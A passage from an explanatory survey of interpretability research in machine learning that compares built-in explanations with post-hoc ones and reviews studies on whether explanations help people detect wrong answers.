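Their own models satisfy these by computing

$$\hat{y} = \hat{a} + \sum_i \hat{\pi}_i(x)\,z_i$$

where $\hat{y}$ is the output, $\hat{a}$ is a constant, and $z_i$ is a readable feature of the input. The coefficient $\hat{\pi}_i(x)$ says how much that feature counts. In an ordinary linear model the coefficients are fixed, but here a neural network reads the input $x$ and produces new ones each time.

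Several of the systems described earlier fall short of this standard:

| Explanation | Part of the model | Immediately before the answer | Readable features |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME's word weights | No | No | Yes |
| QED's links | Yes, as a separate output | No | Yes |
| Chen and Durrett's alignment | Yes | For the sentence, but not for the final span | Phrases are readable, but their vectors include context |
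| Steerling-8B's concepts | Yes | Yes, along with a residual | Only if the names fit |

Lobet and Chiaromonte say that any post-hoc explanation is a rationalisation, since most models contain no scores of this kind to discover. That is a fair objection to a method presented as recovering such scores, but it doesn't apply to one presented only as showing what happens when the input changes.

Their definition also doesn't guarantee that a reader can predict such changes. Suppose a model of this type judges whether "gravity" is the correct answer, with $z_i = 1$ for each sentence in the passage and a constant of −1. It gives the sentence "falls under gravity" a coefficient of 3 and a sentence about showers 0.5. The output is −1 + 3 + 0.5 = 2.5, which is positive, meaning "true". If the coefficients stayed the same, removing the gravity sentence would give −1 + 0.5 = −0.5, or "false". But the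 network recalculates the coefficients for the shortened passage and might now give the showers sentence 2, which makes the output 1 and the answer still "true".

Lobet and Chiaromonte themselves found a different weakness when they trained models to detect triangles in simple artificial pictures. One model, whose coefficients came from a basic layer of artificial neurons, was very accurate, but the coefficients located the triangles barely better than chance. The network had apparently computed the answer early and then spread it over the picture as meaningless numbers that added up correctly, so the explanation was aligned but useless.

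A network better suited to images produced sensible coefficients, and showing it the correct regions for 25 training images improved the coefficients further. These models took about twice as long to train as ordinary ones. All the experiments used images, so they don't show whether the same remedy would work for text.

### Equally accurate models with different reasons

If two models are equally accurate but use different evidence, their explanations can conflict even when both are faithful. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) uses the term "decision-basis multiplicity" for cases where such models also give the same answer for the same input.

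Explanations often seem to differ between models that make the same predictions. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) reports that such models gave importance to different features in more than a third of cases. Explanations of models built from decision trees differed systematically from those of linear models under both SHAP and LIME. The paper raises this as a problem for audits that check a model's accuracy and then report its SHAP scores, without asking whether another accurate model would yield a different explanation of the same decision. *Consistent Explanations in the Face of Model Indeterminacy via Ensembling* (2023) notes that a company that regularly retrains its model could give customers changing reasons for similar decisions.

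This argument also applies to built-in explanations, although people often use it against post-hoc ones. Two alignment systems could have the same F1 even if one chooses the February date mainly because it matches "Super Bowl 50" and the other mainly because it matches "played". Each alignment would accurately record its own system's calculation, but neither would show why the answer is February.

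*Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026) argues that if two models reach the same answer in different ways, their explanations should differ, and a method that gives both the same explanation has failed. On this view, conflicting explanations are a problem only for someone who reads an explanation of a model as an explanation of the world. In reading comprehension, that person can at least check the passage, but someone refused a loan has no passage to check and may reasonably ask why the bank chose this model over an equally accurate one that would have given other reasons.

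Rudin sees the variety of accurate models as an advantage, since experts can choose the one whose reasons make most sense to them. Her argument that readable models probably exist also depends on this variety. A developer could likewise choose the alignment system that relies on names over the one that relies on verbs. Built-in explanations make this choice easier because the developer doesn't first have to rule out an error in the explanation method.

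Averaging several models is a partial remedy. If two of Lobet and Chiaromonte's models assign coefficients of 3 and 1 to a sentence, the average model assigns it 2, and its output is still a readable sum. Most designs are harder to combine. SemanticILP, for example, adds up the confidence of five solvers, each with its own graph.

### The case for explaining afterwards

Post-hoc methods work on models people already use. Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm*, point out that most companies lack the expertise to build readable models and prefer general-purpose ones they can use immediately. Researchers who design readable models are therefore always trying to catch up. Swamy and colleagues concede that explaining a model afterwards does not affect its accuracy or require extra work in training.

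In *Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), including Rudin, prefer readable models where they are feasible. But they say that no readable design is known for many modern models, including large language models, so post-hoc methods are often the only tools available. Steerling-8B is at most a partial exception, because its readable layer sits on top of an opaque network.

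Supporters of explaining afterwards can also point to tests that compare explanations with model behaviour, such as those by Ye and colleagues and by Mudrakarta and colleagues. If a method repeatedly predicts what a model will do, users have a reason to trust the method regardless of how it works.

Madsen and colleagues are unconvinced, and describe a cycle in which researchers propose a post-hoc method, others show that it is unfaithful, and someone proposes a new one. No method comes with a guarantee of faithfulness, so even if a faithful one appeared, nobody could be sure of recognising it. A method that works on one model and task may not work on another, and even if it predicts 84% of changes correctly, users can't tell from that which of its next explanations will be wrong.

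They are equally critical of built-in explanations, because usually only one part of the model is readable and the rest is an ordinary neural network. They give attention and module networks as examples. Lobet and Chiaromonte acknowledge that their design moves the opaque part from the features to the coefficients.

Moving the opaque step can still be worthwhile if it gives the reader something easier to check. A reader can see that an alignment has paired the wrong names, even without being able to check directly why BERT scores August 18 highest.

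### What "interpretable" means

The two sides also use "interpretable" differently. Zachary Lipton wrote in a 2018 paper that the term has no agreed meaning, even though researchers use it as if it were mathematical. The appendix of *Inherently Interpretable Machine Learning* (Zschech, Weinzierl and Kraus, 2026) collects definitions from 13 publications, including Lipton's. Some define interpretability as a property of the model, and others say it depends on who is looking. Several equate it with explainability, while Rudin keeps the two strictly apart.

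Lipton separates three kinds of transparency:

- **Simulatability:** a person can understand the model as a whole. (The measure of simulatability used earlier is weaker, because it asks only whether people can predict the outputs.)
- **Decomposability:** a person can understand each part, such as a single weight.
- **Algorithmic transparency:** a person can understand how the training procedure works.

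TableILP is largely decomposable because every match and penalty has a meaning, but nobody could work through its thousands of table rows and about 50 types of constraint in their head. Chen and Durrett's system is decomposable only in its last few steps, a difference that is lost if both systems are simply called "interpretable".

Rudin agrees that no single definition of interpretability is enough, and says each field needs its own. That answers Lipton as long as people state which definition they are using. It also means that calling a system interpretable is not enough to defend it.

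### Models built for testing

Madsen and colleagues look for a middle way between building transparency in and explaining afterwards. They would keep general-purpose networks but train them so that explanations become easier to test or more faithful, and they describe three versions of this idea.

One approach is to make the faithfulness of explanations measurable. Removing words at random during training makes deletion tests more reliable, for the same reason that masking tests suit Steerling-8B. Researchers have done this with RoBERTa and GPT-2 without changing the models' structure.

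Once the test is reliable, a program can search for the explanation that does best on it, such as the rationale of a given length with the highest comprehensiveness. In the example with two interchangeable sentences about gravity, deleting either one leaves the probability at 0.9, so a search over single sentences finds nothing. A search over pairs finds that deleting both lowers it to 0.1. The search becomes difficult because there are many combinations to test. A passage of 20 sentences has 190 pairs and 1,140 sets of three, and Madsen and colleagues name efficient searching as one of the main unsolved problems. The explanation is also limited by what the test measures, so a rationale found this way shows which sentences the answer depends on, but not how the model compared them with the question.

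Another version trains the model so that a particular explanation method becomes faithful to it. For instance, a second network might choose the important words while the first learns to answer from them. Early attempts had the same weakness as select-then-predict models. As with those models, training the two networks separately partly fixes it.

The last version is a model that explains itself in words, as language models do. Madsen and colleagues consider this version the most dangerous because people write or approve the explanations used in training without knowing how the model works, so the model learns to be convincing. In 2024 they saw little evidence that such explanations were faithful. Mayne and colleagues' later results are more favourable, at least for the average explanation.

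Madsen and colleagues still accept the older approaches. They would welcome a company's decision to use a readable model, provided the company also measures whether the model's explanations are faithful.

### Do explanations help people catch wrong answers?

Even a faithful explanation may not help anyone notice a mistake. *Do Explanations Help Users Detect Errors in Open-Domain QA?* (González et al., 2021) tests this by having people accept or reject answers from a system that searches for its own documents. Some participants read the explanations on a screen, and others heard them, as they would from a voice assistant. Explanations taken from the retrieved documents could help people more than a well-calibrated confidence score did. But the best type of explanation for readers was not the best for listeners, so a result from one setting may not hold in the other.

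Feng and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *What can AI do for me?*, used a quiz game in which players hear a question bit by bit and can interrupt to answer. Trivia experts and novices played with a computer teammate that could show its guesses, highlight important words and display related training examples. The researchers judged each display by whether people played better with it rather than whether they liked it. The test is demanding because players must decide quickly whether the computer is right.

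A language model's explanations can make people less careful. In an experiment reported in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025), 308 people answered factual questions with a model's help. Explanations made them rely more on the model's answers, right or wrong. They relied less on wrong answers when the model gave sources or when its explanation contradicted itself. People apparently took a fluent explanation as a sign of competence, while sources and contradictions gave them something to check.

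This resembles the result of the QED study, in which handmade links helped people recognise wrong answers although no model had used them. Moshkovitz and colleagues accept that faithfulness may be unnecessary when a user only wants to know whether to rely on a particular answer. Faithfulness matters more to a developer who wants to repair the model, or to anyone who needs to know whether the model used something it shouldn't have.

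Machine-learning papers on explanation still rarely include studies with people. Moshkovitz and colleagues used a language model to classify 617 such papers from three major conferences in 2023 and 2024. About 56% claimed to test faithfulness, but only 11% included a study with users. These percentages are approximate, since the model's classifications matched the researchers' own in 88% of 25 checks. The researchers also surveyed 34 people who had used explanation methods in their work. About three quarters said the methods had helped at least moderately, and 44% said they didn't know how to check the quality of an explanation.

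None of the three studies by González, Feng and Kim compares a built-in explanation with a post-hoc one for the same model. Sydorova and colleagues did compare attention with LIME and input perturbation, but they asked people to identify the better of two models rather than catch individual errors. A direct comparison would need one system, such as Chen and Durrett's, and a fixed set of right and wrong answers. One group of people would see the alignment, another LIME's highlighted words, and a third only the answer. The researchers would have to count how often each group rejected correct answers as well as how often it caught wrong ones, because otherwise an explanation that made people suspicious of every answer would look like a success.
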